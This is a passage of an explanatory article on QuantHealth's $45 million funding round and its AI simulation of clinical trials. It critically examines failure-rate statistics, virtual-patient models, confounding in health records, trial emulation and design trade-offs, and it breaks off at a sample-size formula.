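# QuantHealth's $45 million funding round and the simulation of clinical trials with AI

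## The August 2026 funding round and the problem of failed trials

QuantHealth is an Israeli company that sells software for predicting how a clinical trial will turn out before any patient enrols. On 4 August 2026 it announced that it had raised $45 million in Series B funding. A Series B is usually a young company's second large sale of shares to venture investors, made when it has a product and some customers and needs money to grow. Globes reported in *Israeli clinical trial simulation co QuantiHealth raises $45m* (2026) that Qumra Capital led the round and eight other investors joined: Pitango HealthTech, Sanofi Ventures (the investment arm of the French drug company Sanofi), Artofin Venture Capital Fund, Bertelsmann Healthcare Investments, GC Ventures, NewHealth Ventures, Shoni Top Ventures and Esplanade Ventures.

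Orr Inbar, the chief executive, and Arnon Horev, the chief of strategy and operations, founded QuantHealth in 2020. Inbar had worked at the health-data company ConcertAI. Horev had led business operations at Nucleai, a life sciences company, and managed marketing and sales at the device maker EarlySense, according to CTech's *QuantHealth raises $45 million Series B to bring AI simulations*. QuantHealth employs about 85 people in Tel Aviv and New York. The Israel Innovation Authority's *quant health ltd*, an entry in the government agency's company listings, gives the same headcount and lists the company's stage as "initial revenues".

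QuantHealth plans to spend the money on new AI models, larger proprietary datasets, more scientific validation, coverage of more than 40 diseases, and products for commercial planning as well as trial design, according to HLTH's *QuantHealth Secures $45 Million Series B Led by Qumra Capital* (2026). Commercial planning means deciding how to position a treatment and bring it to market. Pennic (2026), in *Beyond Real-World Trial Iteration*, added that the company will hire more people to sell the software and work with clients.

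The figure of 40 diseases is a target. Inbar told the trade press that the company has so far simulated trials in 30 indications, meaning specific diseases or conditions for which a company tests or sells a drug. Some of the coverage calls these 30 "therapeutic areas", but a therapeutic area is much broader (oncology is a single one), so a buyer should ask for the list. None of the coverage breaks the $45 million down by purpose, so it is unclear how much will go to validation. Outsiders have the most reason to care about validation spending, because the claim of up to 90% accuracy across more than 600 simulated trials is the company's own.

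The case for the product starts with the more than 90% of drugs that enter clinical trials but never reach the market. QuantHealth attributes 75% of the failures to efficacy or safety, meaning that the drug did not work well enough or did harm. In Fierce Healthcare's *QuantHealth raises $45M series B to accelerate AI-driven clinical trial simulations*, Inbar argues that most of these problems "could have been caught earlier". Whether that is plausible depends on what researchers learn from a trial and when they learn it.

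### What the phases test

A company that wants to sell a new drug has to convince a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that the drug works and is acceptably safe. The company that pays for a trial and is responsible for it is called the sponsor. The sponsor's written plan, called the protocol, covers who may enrol, what they receive, what the investigators measure and how they will analyse it. Testing in people normally has three phases.

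In phase 1, a few dozen people take the drug. They are often healthy volunteers, though in cancer trials they are usually patients. Doses start low, and the investigators watch for side effects and measure how much of the drug reaches the blood and how long it stays there. Phase 2 enrols patients with the disease, typically between a hundred and a few hundred, and gives the first serious indication of whether the drug helps and at what dose. Phase 3 enrols hundreds or thousands, compares the drug with a placebo or existing treatment, and supplies most of the evidence for the regulator's decision.

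Phase 3 trials and many phase 2 trials are randomised. A computer assigns each patient at random to the new drug or to the control arm, which receives a placebo or the existing treatment. With enough patients, the two groups are similar on average in age, severity of disease and even traits that nobody recorded. If their outcomes then differ, the cause is either the drug or chance, and statisticians can calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

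That calculation holds only if the sponsor has said beforehand which outcome counts. A trial's measured outcomes are called its endpoints, and the primary endpoint determines whether the trial succeeds. In a heart failure trial, it might be death or hospital admission within a year. If the primary endpoint weren't fixed in advance, a sponsor could test a useless drug on 20 unrelated outcomes and accept any result that luck would produce one time in 20. The chance of at least one false "success" would then be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

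Trial size also affects safety findings, and some harms are discovered late simply because earlier trials were too small. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 1,000, the chance of at least one case is about 5% in a phase 1 trial with 50 people on the drug and about 95% in a phase 3 programme with 3,000.

### Why drugs fail, and how often

A drug can miss its primary endpoint because it does not work. For example, the protein it blocks may not drive the disease in people, even if it did in mice. But a drug that does work can also miss if the trial had too few patients, the wrong dose, too short a follow-up, or a mixture of patients in which only some could benefit. Both cases are recorded as failures of efficacy, but redesigning the trial can only help in the second. If the drug does nothing for anybody, the most a good forecast can do is give the sponsor a reason not to run the trial.

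This is why the 75% needs some care. The figure goes back at least to 2022, when QuantHealth wrote in a funding announcement that nearly 75% of failures came from lack of safety and efficacy, "caused by lack of drug-population and drug-protocol fit". The second half of that claim is far stronger than the first. It puts the blame on a mismatch between the drug and the trial, which is convenient for a company that sells help with matching them. The 75% itself gives no support for it, since it lumps inert drugs together with badly tested ones. (The remaining quarter would include drugs that sponsors dropped for commercial reasons.)

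The success rates for each phase have a clearer source. In an August 2024 press release, QuantHealth quoted a "national rate" of 28.9% for phase 2 and 57.8% for phase 3 and listed its own accuracy percentages beside them, although success rates and accuracy measure different things. Both rates come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a report by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), the American biotechnology industry's trade association, with the data firm Informa and the analytics firm QLS Advisors. The report was published in February 2021 and covers 12,728 phase transitions in 9,704 drug development programmes, according to CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020* (2021). A programme is one drug under development for one disease, and a transition is its exit from a phase, usually because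 the sponsor advanced or suspended it.

The report's rates work out as follows for 100 drugs that enter phase 1.

| Stage | Share that moved on | Left of the original 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52.0% | 52 |
| Phase 2 | 28.9% | 15 |
| Phase 3 | 57.8% | 9 |
| Regulatory review | 90.6% | 8 |

Multiplying the four shares gives 7.9%, the overall likelihood of approval published in BIO (2021), which also gave an average of 10.5 years from phase 1 to approval. So "more than 90% fail" is correct for drugs, counted from the start of phase 1, but not for trials; most programmes that reach phase 3 get through it. The same 2024 press release said that 90 percent of "clinical trials" fail, and MedCity News' *QuantHealth Snags $45M to Simulate Clinical Trials Before Patients Ever Enroll* repeated the error with a "90% trial failure rate".

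Of the 92 drugs that drop out, 48 do so in phase 1, before anyone has properly tested whether they work. Another 37 drop out in phase 2 and only about six in phase 3, though those six are expensive because phase 3 trials are the largest. QuantHealth's 2024 accuracy figures by phase covered phases 2 and 3. On these numbers, a drug entering phase 2 has about a 15% chance of eventual approval, and a drug entering phase 3 about 52%. A sponsor buying a forecast at either point should start from that base rate, the share of comparable drugs that succeed, before looking at the drug in question.

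The 28.9% figure is the share of programmes that went on to phase 3, out of those that either advanced from phase 2 or were stopped there. This differs from the share of phase 2 trials that meet their primary endpoint, because a sponsor may abandon a drug that met its endpoint if a competitor got there first or the money ran out, or continue after a miss if a subgroup looked promising. The share of trials that meet their endpoints is probably higher than 28.9%, and a tool that predicts endpoints should be compared against that share.

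Success rates have also drifted, mostly down. PharmTech (2016) reported that the chance of approval from phase 1 was about one in ten for 2006 to 2015, and BIO found in that earlier edition that 30.7% of drugs advanced from phase 2. Buntz (2023) remarked in *QuantHealth taking a data-driven predictive approach to simulate clinical trials* that success rates had not improved in recent decades, which is consistent with the BIO figures. More recently, 14 major drug companies had a higher clinical success rate of 10.8% over 2018 to 2022, but large companies are a selected group, so the difference is weak evidence of a recovery.

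Approval rates also vary widely between diseases. In the 2006–2015 data, drugs for blood disorders had a 26.1% chance of approval from phase 1, while cancer drugs had a 5.1% chance. Within cancer, drugs for blood cancers succeeded twice as often as drugs for solid tumours. A forecast based only on a drug's disease and phase would therefore be a good deal more accurate than one based on the overall average.

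### Three things called simulation

To address these failure rates, QuantHealth simulates trials before they are run. Drug companies have already used simulation for decades, and the word covers at least three quite different activities.

To simulate a trial design, statisticians assume an effect for the drug, generate thousands of artificial datasets from that effect plus random variation, run the planned analysis on each, and count how often the trial succeeds. Suppose 30% of patients improve on the existing treatment and the sponsor hopes for 45% on the new drug. With 160 patients in each arm and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 80% of the simulated trials succeed. If the drug raises the figure only to 37.5%, about 30% succeed. Such simulations are useful for choosing the number of patients, or for checking how a complicated design behaves when many of them drop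 out. They cannot show whether 45% or 37.5% is nearer the truth, because the statistician chooses the effect before running the simulation.

Pharmacologists build mechanistic models, in which equations stand for processes in the body. A very simple one has the concentration of a drug in the blood, C, fall after a dose at a rate proportional to the amount left, and links concentration to effect by

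E = E_max × C / (EC₅₀ + C)

where E_max is the largest effect the drug can have and EC₅₀ is the concentration that produces half of it. At that concentration, doubling C raises the effect from 50% to 67% of the maximum, and further doublings add less and less, which is useful to know when choosing a dose. Larger models add the target protein, the cells it acts on and the course of the disease, often with dozens of equations. The modeller takes the constants from laboratory work and earlier trials, then varies them to represent a range of patients. Here the effect does come out of the model, but only as far as somebody has understood the biology and written it down. If the drug's target has nothing to do with the disease and the equations assume that it does, the model will predict a benefit anyway.

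QuantHealth trains a model on the records of very large numbers of patients (it claimed 350 million in 2024), together with information about drugs and what they do in the body. The model estimates how each patient in a planned trial would respond, and these estimates are added up to forecast the trial's result. Inbar told MedCity News that the software is meant to help answer whether a trial will succeed and whether the sponsor should change the endpoints, the patients or some other part of the design. Because the model learns from data, nobody has to enter the size of the effect or write out the biology in equations, although the company does supply known links between drugs, proteins and diseases.

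Design simulation and models that learn from patient records can work together. A statistician could use the effect that QuantHealth's model predicts, instead of a hopeful guess, to work out how many patients to enrol. But the two approaches go wrong in different ways, and the long record of design simulation in drug development is not evidence that a model trained on patient records works. Such a model's accuracy depends on how far the patterns in those records carry over to the trial. The records come from ordinary care, where doctors choose each patient's drug instead of assigning it at random. They also include no patients who have taken a drug that has not yet been tested in a trial, so the model has to predict that drug's effect from similar older ones.

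## Building virtual patients and predicting their response to a new drug

A virtual patient is a computer representation of one person, built from health records. A model then predicts how the virtual patient would respond to a treatment. Companies also use the term "digital twin", which overstates the likeness because the representation includes only what doctors and insurers recorded.

Suppose a sponsor is planning a trial of a new heart failure drug, with hospital admission within a year as the primary endpoint. The modellers first search a database for people with the right diagnosis, age and severity, and none of the conditions that the protocol excludes. Even a large database can contain very few matches. BREAKWATER, a phase 3 trial, enrolled people with metastatic colorectal cancer and a mutation that only 8 to 12% of such patients carry. *From data matching to trial calibrated digital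 twins*, published by Unlearn, a company that sells digital twins, reports that just five patients in the company's data met all the entry criteria. Unlearn was arguing for its own alternative to matching, so it had a reason to pick an extreme case, but many cancer trials now select patients by mutation.

Each selected patient then needs a starting date, which epidemiologists call time zero. In a trial this is usually the day of randomisation. Health records have no such day, and a poorly chosen date can make an ineffective drug appear to prolong life. For example, modellers might measure every patient's survival from diagnosis and count as "treated" anyone who later received the drug. Somebody who got it six months after diagnosis must have survived those six months, while the untreated group includes people who died before they could get it. The usual remedy is to start measuring both groups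 at a moment when the doctor could have chosen either option, and to describe each patient using only what was in the record by then.

That history now has to become something a model can compute with. QuantHealth has not published its method, but researchers at the University of Tokyo have explained a comparable one in detail. Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, trained a model on the hospital records of about 340,000 patients. They wrote each history as a sequence of entries in order of time, such as a diagnosis, a prescription, a laboratory result or a gap of so many days. The model has a vocabulary of 17,995 such entries. It takes the sequence so far, assigns a probability to every possible next entry, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats, much as a language model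 produces text word by word. The probability of a whole history is the product of the steps:

P(e₁, …, e_T) = P(e₁) × P(e₂ | e₁) × … × P(e_T | e₁, …, e_{T−1})

where e_t is entry number t. Because the draws are random, each run can give the same patient a different future. Akagi and colleagues ran 256 futures for each case. If a patient dies in 32 of them, the predicted risk of death is 12.5%.

The drug needs an encoding too. If thousands of people in the records took it, the model can treat its name as one more entry and learn what tends to follow. A new drug's name carries no such information, so QuantHealth describes the drug through a knowledge graph. This is a database of linked facts, for example that a drug blocks a certain protein and that the protein plays a part in a certain disease. The graph has more than 5 million data points from over 30 sources, according to QuantHealth's *Predict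 How Any Patient Will Respond to Any Therapy*, and its links run from the drug to its target, the biological pathway, the cell, the part of the body and finally the disease. The software turns a drug's hundreds or thousands of connections into a "signature". Presumably, drugs with similar connections get similar signatures.

Finally, the model predicts each patient's outcome twice, once with the drug added to their history at time zero and once with the placebo or existing treatment. The difference between the two predictions is the drug's predicted effect for that patient, and the average difference across all selected patients is its predicted effect in the trial. According to Frost & Sullivan's *Entrepreneurial Company of the Year* (2024), a promotional text that accompanied a business award, QuantHealth made both predictions for a planned phase 2b trial in acute respiratory distress syndrome,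 a severe form of lung failure. It forecast the primary endpoint and overall survival for the placebo and experimental arms.

### What QuantHealth has disclosed

QuantHealth's figure of 350 million patients dates back to at least 2023, when Buntz reported it along with figures of 100,000 molecules and 180,000 clinical trials. Buntz (2026) explained in *The startup QuantHealth claims it can predict how any patient will respond* that the patient records are insurance claims and electronic health records with identifying details removed. Inbar said in that interview that the company has "the entire U.S. population at our fingertips". The United States has roughly 340 million people, so the count probably includes people who have died, people in other countries, or duplicates of people who changed insurer. In December 2024, QuantHealth announced a partnership with Atropos Health that added access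 to another 300 million records, according to the trade site Practical Patient Care. Many of these could belong to people already counted.

QuantHealth announced its current model, the Large Real-World Drug Model (LRDM v1.0), in May 2025. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, but trained on patient databases and the knowledge graph instead of text. Eran Barash, the company's head of machine learning, said in the announcement that the model has 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and that the training data covered 100 million patients and 30 billion "drug-patient pairs".

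The last figure works out at 300 pairs per patient, but hardly anyone takes 300 different drugs. QuantHealth may be counting each repeat prescription, each drug at each point in a patient's history, or pairs it generated artificially. These would be very different kinds of evidence, and the company has not said which it is counting.

Barash also said that LRDM v1.0 is about 100 times larger than its predecessor and uses 500 times more data. That implies the older model had about 1.4 million parameters and, if the comparison is by patients, used the records of only 200,000 people. Yet Pulse 2.0's *QuantHealth Launches Katina To Help Pharma Researchers Run Significant Protocols At Scale* described the 2023 product as trained on data from 350 million patients. Most likely, 350 million is the size of the pool from which QuantHealth picked patients for each job. This fits with Frost & Sullivan's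 report that in 2024 the company took one to two months to build a separate model for each trial.

LRDM v1.0 has no more parameters than the Tokyo model, which has 146 million and which Akagi and colleagues trained in just over two days on four graphics processors. Any advantage QuantHealth has lies in its data and its description of drugs. One benefit it claims from its larger dataset is transfer learning, in which the model learns general patterns from large groups of patients and applies them to rare diseases with few records. Patterns such as how age or failing kidneys affect survival should carry over well. How a rare disease responds to a particular drug is less likely to carry over, and the announcement included no results for rare diseases.

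In July 2025 QuantHealth promised version 1.1 for later that year. There is no public sign that it came out, and MedCity News mentioned no newer version when it reported Inbar's description of the technology in August 2026. QuantHealth has not disclosed how many of its patients have laboratory results or doctors' notes as well as claims, how it turns the graph into a signature, or how the model corrects for doctors choosing who gets which drug. That correction is the most important of these for a buyer to ask about.

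### The effect the model has to estimate

Statisticians describe the effect of a drug with two potential outcomes for each patient. Y(1) is what would happen to the patient with the drug, and Y(0) is what would happen without it. Let Y be 1 if the patient goes into hospital within a year and 0 otherwise. The effect for patients with a given set of features X, such as age, diagnosis and test results, is the average

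τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

A value of −0.15 means that the drug prevents 15 admissions for every 100 such patients. Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without the drug. A randomised trial addresses this because its untreated group shows what would have happened to the treated group without the drug. In ordinary care, the two groups usually differ from the start. If sicker patients tend to receive the drug, their worse outcomes make it look less effective than it is, a problem epidemiologists call confounding.

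In an invented example, half of 1,000 heart failure patients have mild cases and half have severe ones. Doctors give the drug mostly to the severe cases.

| | On the drug | Admitted | Not on the drug | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| All | 500 | 170 (34%) | 500 | 140 (28%) |

The drug cuts admissions by 10 percentage points in mild cases and by 20 in severe ones, so giving it to everyone instead of no one would prevent 15 admissions per 100 patients. But the bottom row suggests that it causes six extra admissions per 100. An analyst who knows which patients were severe can compare patients of the same severity and get the right answer. If the records don't show severity, the analyst has only the bottom row, and adding another 349 million patients would make the estimate more precise without correcting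 it.

Estimating τ(x) from the records requires two conditions. First, among patients with the same recorded features, the doctor's choice of treatment must be unrelated to how the patient would have fared. Second, some patients with those features must have taken the drug and others not. For drugs already on the market, the first condition is the main problem. For a new drug, the comparison is impossible however good the records are, because no one in them took it.

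The Tokyo model shows how doctors' choices get into the predictions. Akagi and colleagues took 195 hospital admissions for COVID-19 in 2023, altered the patients' records and reran the simulations. When they raised the patients' C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, the simulated patients received the antiviral drug remdesivir more often. When they raised creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys, remdesivir use fell, because the guidance at the time advised caution in such patients. The model had learned the hospital's prescribing habits. Such a model also treats a remdesivir prescription as a sign that the patient was ill enough to need it, so adding the drug to a patient's history to test its effect might well increase predicted deaths. Akagi and colleagues did not try this, but QuantHealth says that its platform inserts treatments into patient histories, and its public descriptions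 do not explain how it deals with the problem.

Researchers can't verify the simulated changes against real outcomes either, because nobody observes what would have happened to the same patient with worse kidneys. Akagi and colleagues could only check whether the changes went in the direction that medical knowledge suggests. Simulated deaths rose with age, inflammation and kidney failure, as expected. The researchers had also expected older patients to receive more remdesivir and stay in hospital longer, but the simulations showed no consistent trend in either. Forecasting a trial also requires predicting the size of a drug's effect, because a drug that helps only a little can fail where one that helps a lot would succeed.

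### Reproducing trials of existing drugs

Trial emulation is a better test for drugs already on the market. Researchers use real-world data to estimate what a given randomised trial would find, or did find, and for a completed trial they can compare the two results. They specify who would be eligible for the trial, which treatments it would compare, when follow-up would start, how long it would last and what outcome it would measure, then look for patients in the records who fit. RCT-DUPLICATE, a US project that was among the first to do this systematically, tried to reproduce a series of published drug trials from insurance claims. The results agreed more closely when the claims data could match a trial's design well than when researchers had to use rough substitutes. That is encouraging, but a sponsor with an unusual endpoint or a complicated dosing scheme shouldn't expect results as good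 as the best of these.

More recent work has automated much of the process. TRIALSCOPE, built by Microsoft Research and the US hospital group Providence, reproduced the results of lung and pancreatic cancer trials from patients' electronic records, according to Providence's *Replicating clinical trial results through AI* (2025). EmulatRx, from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, divides the work among five AI agents with roles such as "Clinician" and "Statistician". Its developers tested it on records of patients with heart failure, septic shock, kidney injury, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, and it reproduced "many previously reported treatment effects", according to Weill Cornell Medicine's *AI Research Team Could Streamline Clinical Trial Design*. Neither announcement gave the number of trials attempted or the size of the errors, so they show that emulation can work but not how often.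 The developers also chose trials whose results they could look up, so they could have adjusted an emulation until it matched the known result.

Software can easily get even the first step wrong, which is finding the right patients. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Mayo Clinic, tested three AI systems on building patient groups from artificial hospital databases with 1,024 tables each. The Mayo team's own system got every part right in 44 of 48 attempts, while a version of EmulatRx that the team had adapted for the test never did. The adapted version's program ran without error in 23 attempts, but in 20 of these it returned no patients, even though some qualified. This is weak evidence about EmulatRx itself, because the Mayo team designed the test, adapted the rival and built the winner. Other mistakes are harder to notice than an empty group, because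 a program that confuses a prescription with a dose actually given, or picks the wrong date, still returns a group that looks normal.

The most precise figures come from Flatiron Health, a company that collects the records of US cancer patients. In *From Real-World Data (RWD) to Digital Twins*, Griffith, Manfredonia and colleagues trained four kinds of model on 12,088 people with advanced lung cancer who had started standard chemotherapy between 2011 and 2016, and tested them on another 3,964. Predicted survival curves for the whole test group differed from the real ones by an average of 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points. In *Digital twin models for counterfactual prediction in NSCLC*, Cohen, Griffith and Estevez (2026) then compared predictions with the results of two actual trials, IMpower131 and IMpower132, and found average differences in survival of less than 5%.

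These trials tested whether adding the immunotherapy atezolizumab to chemotherapy helps. Flatiron's models were trained only on data from patients on chemotherapy, so they could forecast Y(0), the outcome without the new drug, but not what atezolizumab would add. The validation therefore supports using such models to estimate how a control arm will do, but it is no evidence that they can predict whether a drug works.

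The forecasts were also much better for groups than for individuals. Griffith and colleagues reported a C-index, a measure of how well a model ranks patients, of 0.66 to 0.70. Roughly, this means that for two patients picked at random, the model correctly predicts which will die first about two times in three, compared with one in two for a coin toss. The survival curves could still be so close because errors about individuals largely cancel out in the average. Flatiron's accuracy for individuals was this limited even though it had detailed cancer records and a treatment that doctors had used for years. QuantHealth promises on its website to predict how "any patient" will respond to "any therapy", and Inbar stood by that claim when Buntz asked about it.

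Even for groups, an error of five percentage points can be serious. Suppose a trial has 150 patients in each arm, and 40% of those on placebo and 30% of those on the drug will be hospitalized. The trial has about a 45% chance of reaching statistical significance. A model that predicts a hospitalization rate of 25% in the drug arm would forecast a chance of about 80%.

A model can also be good at predicting a patient's outlook but poor at choosing a treatment. In August 2026, Yesil Science's *AI fails to predict pancreatic cancer drug choice* reported on an AI system that assessed risk in pancreatic cancer better than other biomarkers but failed its main test, which was to match patients with the right drug. Similarly, a trial simulator might describe the control arm very well and still get the drug's effect wrong.

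### What the records leave out

To predict who will respond to a drug, a model needs data on the features that determine response. Auger, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning detects hidden treatment response patterns*, tested how much this matters by simulating a trial. They generated 1,000 artificial patients with seven features each and wrote a rule by which three of the features, X, Y and Z, determined whether the treatment worked. X and Y were measurements, and Z was a trait that a patient either had or lacked. Patients with a very high X always responded. For most of the others, response depended on having Z and a middling value of Y. Under this rule, 43.7% of patients could benefit.

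Auger and colleagues randomised the patients and analysed the results in the usual way. The treatment worked on average and seemed to help every subgroup they examined, although more than half of the patients did not benefit. They then trained a common machine-learning method on the same trial, and it correctly classified 97.8% of patients as responders or non-responders. When they removed Z, a single yes-or-no feature, accuracy fell to 69.4%. Predicting "no response" for everyone would have been right for about 56% of patients, so the model lost most of its advantage over that baseline.

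Adding up to 10,000 irrelevant features did not reduce the method's accuracy. Auger and colleagues note that even millions of patients would not have changed their conclusions much. This is a problem for QuantHealth, which advertises 350 million patients and "virtually unlimited statistical power", because greater statistical power reduces random error but not the systematic error caused by a missing feature.

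The artificial trial's data were much cleaner than real medical data. Responders improved by 10 points on average and everyone else by zero, with little variation in either group, and no records were missing. Real drugs seldom divide patients so clearly, so 97.8% is not a realistic target. The drop after removing Z would also have been smaller if another recorded feature had been closely related to Z, which is common in practice. For example, a pharmacy bill for blood pressure tablets is a fair sign that a patient has high blood pressure.

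Claims data contain many such indirect signs but few direct measurements. An insurance claim is essentially a bill, with dates, costs, and codes for the diagnosis, procedure and drug. It usually shows that a laboratory ran a test but not the result. In heart failure, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat helps determine which drugs work, but a diagnosis code gives at best a rough category for it. Claims also tend to omit symptoms, why a patient stopped a drug, and anything the patient paid for privately.

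Claims data could lack some of the features that mattered most in Flatiron's lung cancer models. These included the patient's general fitness on the standard ECOG scale, where the cancer had spread, other diseases, and blood levels of albumin and creatinine. Claims give a good picture of the other diseases and some idea of where the cancer has spread. Fitness scores and blood results normally come from hospital records, and Flatiron used software to extract some of its clinical features from them. A missing feature can hide which patients respond to a drug. It can also leave the confounding uncorrected, because doctors see all this information when they choose a treatment.

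QuantHealth says it has over 10,000 data points per patient covering more than ten years, some of them from free text such as doctors' notes. The one trillion data points that Buntz reported in 2023 average fewer than 3,000 per patient, so the 10,000 figure may describe the best-documented patients, or the database may have grown. The average matters less than whether the data include the decisive features for the disease being studied. Before buying a simulation, a sponsor could list the five or ten measurements its own doctors consider most important and ask how many of the selected patients have a recorded value for each.

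### Predicting a drug that nobody in the records has taken

Inbar told Buntz that forecasting how a lung cancer patient will respond to an immunotherapy already on the market is "the easy version". It is easier than it may look. In *The Patient Puzzle*, Turbine, a company that simulates cancer biology, tried a simple linear regression on about 800 cases from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research database. The regression used only the type of cancer, its stage and the name of the drug. It scored about 75% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Turbine left the test patients out of the training data, but not the drugs they took, so the regression could have learned from other patients how well each drug tends to work. That information is not available for a new drug.

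QuantHealth works mostly with new drugs, including some that have not yet entered phase 1. Patient records still help predict Y(0), since they show how people with the disease fare on existing treatments. To predict Y(1), the model finds drugs with signatures similar to the new drug's and adjusts what it has learned about their effects to account for the differences. *Predicting drug outcome of population via clinical knowledge graph*, by Brbić, Yasunaga and colleagues, presents a similar academic model, PlaNet, which combines the drug's chemistry, the disease's biology and the patients' characteristics.

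The accuracy of the prediction depends on how similar the new drug is to existing ones. If it blocks the same protein as five approved drugs, and those five cut hospital admissions by 10 to 20 percentage points, a forecast of 15 points is reasonable. The new drug could still disappoint, perhaps because too little of it reaches the tissue or it harms the liver, but the other five have shown that blocking the protein helps patients.

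A first-in-class drug works in a way that no approved drug does, so the model lacks that evidence. The most similar drugs in the graph act on other proteins, and the model has to rely on links such as "this protein plays a part in this disease". The evidence for such a link often comes from animals, cells in a dish or genetic studies, and the main purpose of the trial is to find out whether the link holds in patients. If the graph stores the link as a fact, the model assumes what the trial is meant to test. New targets also tend to be less studied, so the signature is based on less evidence.

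Patients in ordinary care also take almost only approved drugs, which regulators approved because they had worked in trials, so drugs that failed are largely missing from the records. Most new drugs fail, and a model trained on hardly any failures could easily be too optimistic about a new one. Trial results can fill some of this gap because they include drugs that did not work, and QuantHealth trains on clinical trial data as well as patient records. But sponsors usually publish averages for each arm of a trial rather than individual patients' records, so these results are better for teaching a model whether a drug worked than which patients benefited.

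QuantHealth takes on many of these hard cases. It counted 110 of the 350 trials it had simulated by July 2025 as tests of first-in-class treatments. One recent customer's drug is very different from the drugs in the patient records. On 7 October 2026, the South Korean company GC Cell announced that it would use QuantHealth's simulations to plan the development of GCC2005, according to a notice on the jobs site Simplify. GCC2005 consists of natural killer cells, a type of immune cell, which GC Cell takes from donated umbilical cord blood and modifies to attack cells carrying a protein called CD5. Its phase 1 trial is for patients whose NK/T-cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer, has returned or resisted treatment. The trial had enrolled nine patients by the end of October 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *GC Cell Unveils Clinical Results of Next-Generation CD5 CAR-NK Therapy*.

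With enough health records, a model can learn how people with this lymphoma do on current treatments. The closest widely used relatives of GCC2005 are CAR-T therapies, which use a different type of immune cell and mostly attack other proteins. The only direct evidence of GCC2005's effects in people comes from its own trial. For a drug like this, the forecast for the control arm may be sound even if the one for the new drug is little more than a guess, so a sponsor should ask to see the two predictions separately, with a list of the drugs from which the model inferred the new drug's effect.

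## Choosing a trial design from thousands of simulated ones

After predicting how each virtual patient would do with and without the drug, the software simulates the trial many times to estimate how likely it is to succeed.

To simulate the heart failure trial with 500 patients in each arm, the software draws 1,000 virtual patients who meet the entry criteria and randomly assigns half of them to the drug and half to placebo. Each patient has a predicted probability of hospital admission, say 27% for one on the drug and 44% for another on placebo, and a random draw based on that probability decides whether the patient is admitted in this run. The software then compares the two arms using the protocol's statistical test. The run counts as a success if the drug arm does better by a statistically significant margin. The software repeats the process with new patients and random draws, perhaps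 10,000 times, and the share of runs that succeed is the trial's predicted probability of success.

With 10,000 runs, chance moves the share of runs in which the trial succeeds by only about one percentage point. But every run uses the same predicted drug effect, which may be wrong. If the drug cuts admissions from 40% to 30%, the trial succeeds in 91% of runs. If the true figure on the drug is instead equally likely to be 25%, 30%, 35% or 40% (no effect), the average success rate is only 58%. Enrolling more patients could raise that to about 76% at most, because the drug has no effect in one of the four cases.

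A sound simulation therefore needs a second, outer loop that varies the drug's effect. PhaseV, a company that sells software for designing trials, used one for a trial of 250 patients. It drew 400 plausible sets of drug effects and simulated 1,000 trials for each. It did this for 75 configurations, each in a fixed and an adaptive version, for a total of 60 million simulated trials. (In an adaptive trial, the investigators look at the results partway through and can drop a treatment that is doing badly.) QuantHealth has disclosed only that it uses a "monte-carlo workflow", meaning simulation by repeated random draws. A sponsor should find out whether a simulated probability of success accounts for uncertainty about the drug's effect or only for chance variation between trials.

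Simulation can also show how much a trial's size might vary. *Designing and evaluating advanced adaptive randomised clinical trials* (2025), a practical guide, includes a simulated trial of three treatments, with bad outcomes in 25%, 20% and 25% of patients respectively. The trial needed an average of 2,871 patients across 10,000 runs, but single runs needed anywhere from 700 to 10,000 patients, so a sponsor that budgeted for the average could run out of money.

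### What the sponsor can change

Most changes that make a trial more likely to succeed have a price.

| Change | How it can help | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower entry criteria | Larger average effect | Fewer eligible patients at each hospital; approval for fewer people |
| Higher dose | Larger effect, until it levels off | More side effects, more patients dropping out |
| Placebo as the comparator instead of an existing treatment | Bigger difference between the arms | Unethical if patients need the existing treatment; less useful to doctors and insurers |
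| Endpoint that changes sooner, such as a blood test | Shorter or smaller trial | The regulator may not accept it as proof that patients benefit |
| Longer follow-up | More events to compare | Higher costs, later launch |

Several of these work by making the trial's question easier. Software that searches only for the highest probability of success will tend to choose a weak comparator and a convenient endpoint, which may leave the sponsor with a successful trial of a drug that nobody will pay for. QuantHealth has tried to address this with Katina, a product launched in November 2023 that simulates hundreds of thousands of combinations of patient groups, treatment parameters and endpoints. Users can compare the protocols on endpoint results, ease of recruitment, likelihood of approval and the drug's performance against competitors. This is sensible, but each extra score is another prediction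 with its own errors, and the accuracy figure in the launch announcement covered only endpoints.

Some of the best design changes have little to do with how patients respond to a drug. Xing, Wu and colleagues describe one in *ClinicalReTrial* (2026). Bausch & Lomb's phase 3 trial of mapracorat, an anti-inflammatory eye treatment for use after cataract surgery, failed because too few patients enrolled, a problem that even a perfect forecast of each patient's response to the drug would not have revealed. The protocol required patients to stay off steroids for 14 days before surgery, and few surgeons were willing to withhold their standard care. The company moved enrolment to the day after surgery, and the next trial went ahead successfully.

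This kind of failure is common. Poor enrolment accounts for two thirds of the failures in the dataset of 20,769 trials that Xing and colleagues used, far more than lack of efficacy and side effects together. QuantHealth's figure for efficacy and safety is much higher, at 75%. The difference may arise because the dataset counts trials instead of drugs and appears to class many trials as successes just because they ran to completion, which would hide failures of efficacy.

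### Leaving out patients who are unlikely to benefit

Narrowing the population is the change that most depends on predicting individual responses. Its appeal comes from the formula for the size of a trial with two equal arms:

n per arm = 2(1.96 + 1.28)² / d²

Here d is the standardised effect, the difference between the two arms' average results divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results vary. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance. The 1.28 gives the trial 90% power, a 90% chance of reaching significance if the true effect is d.

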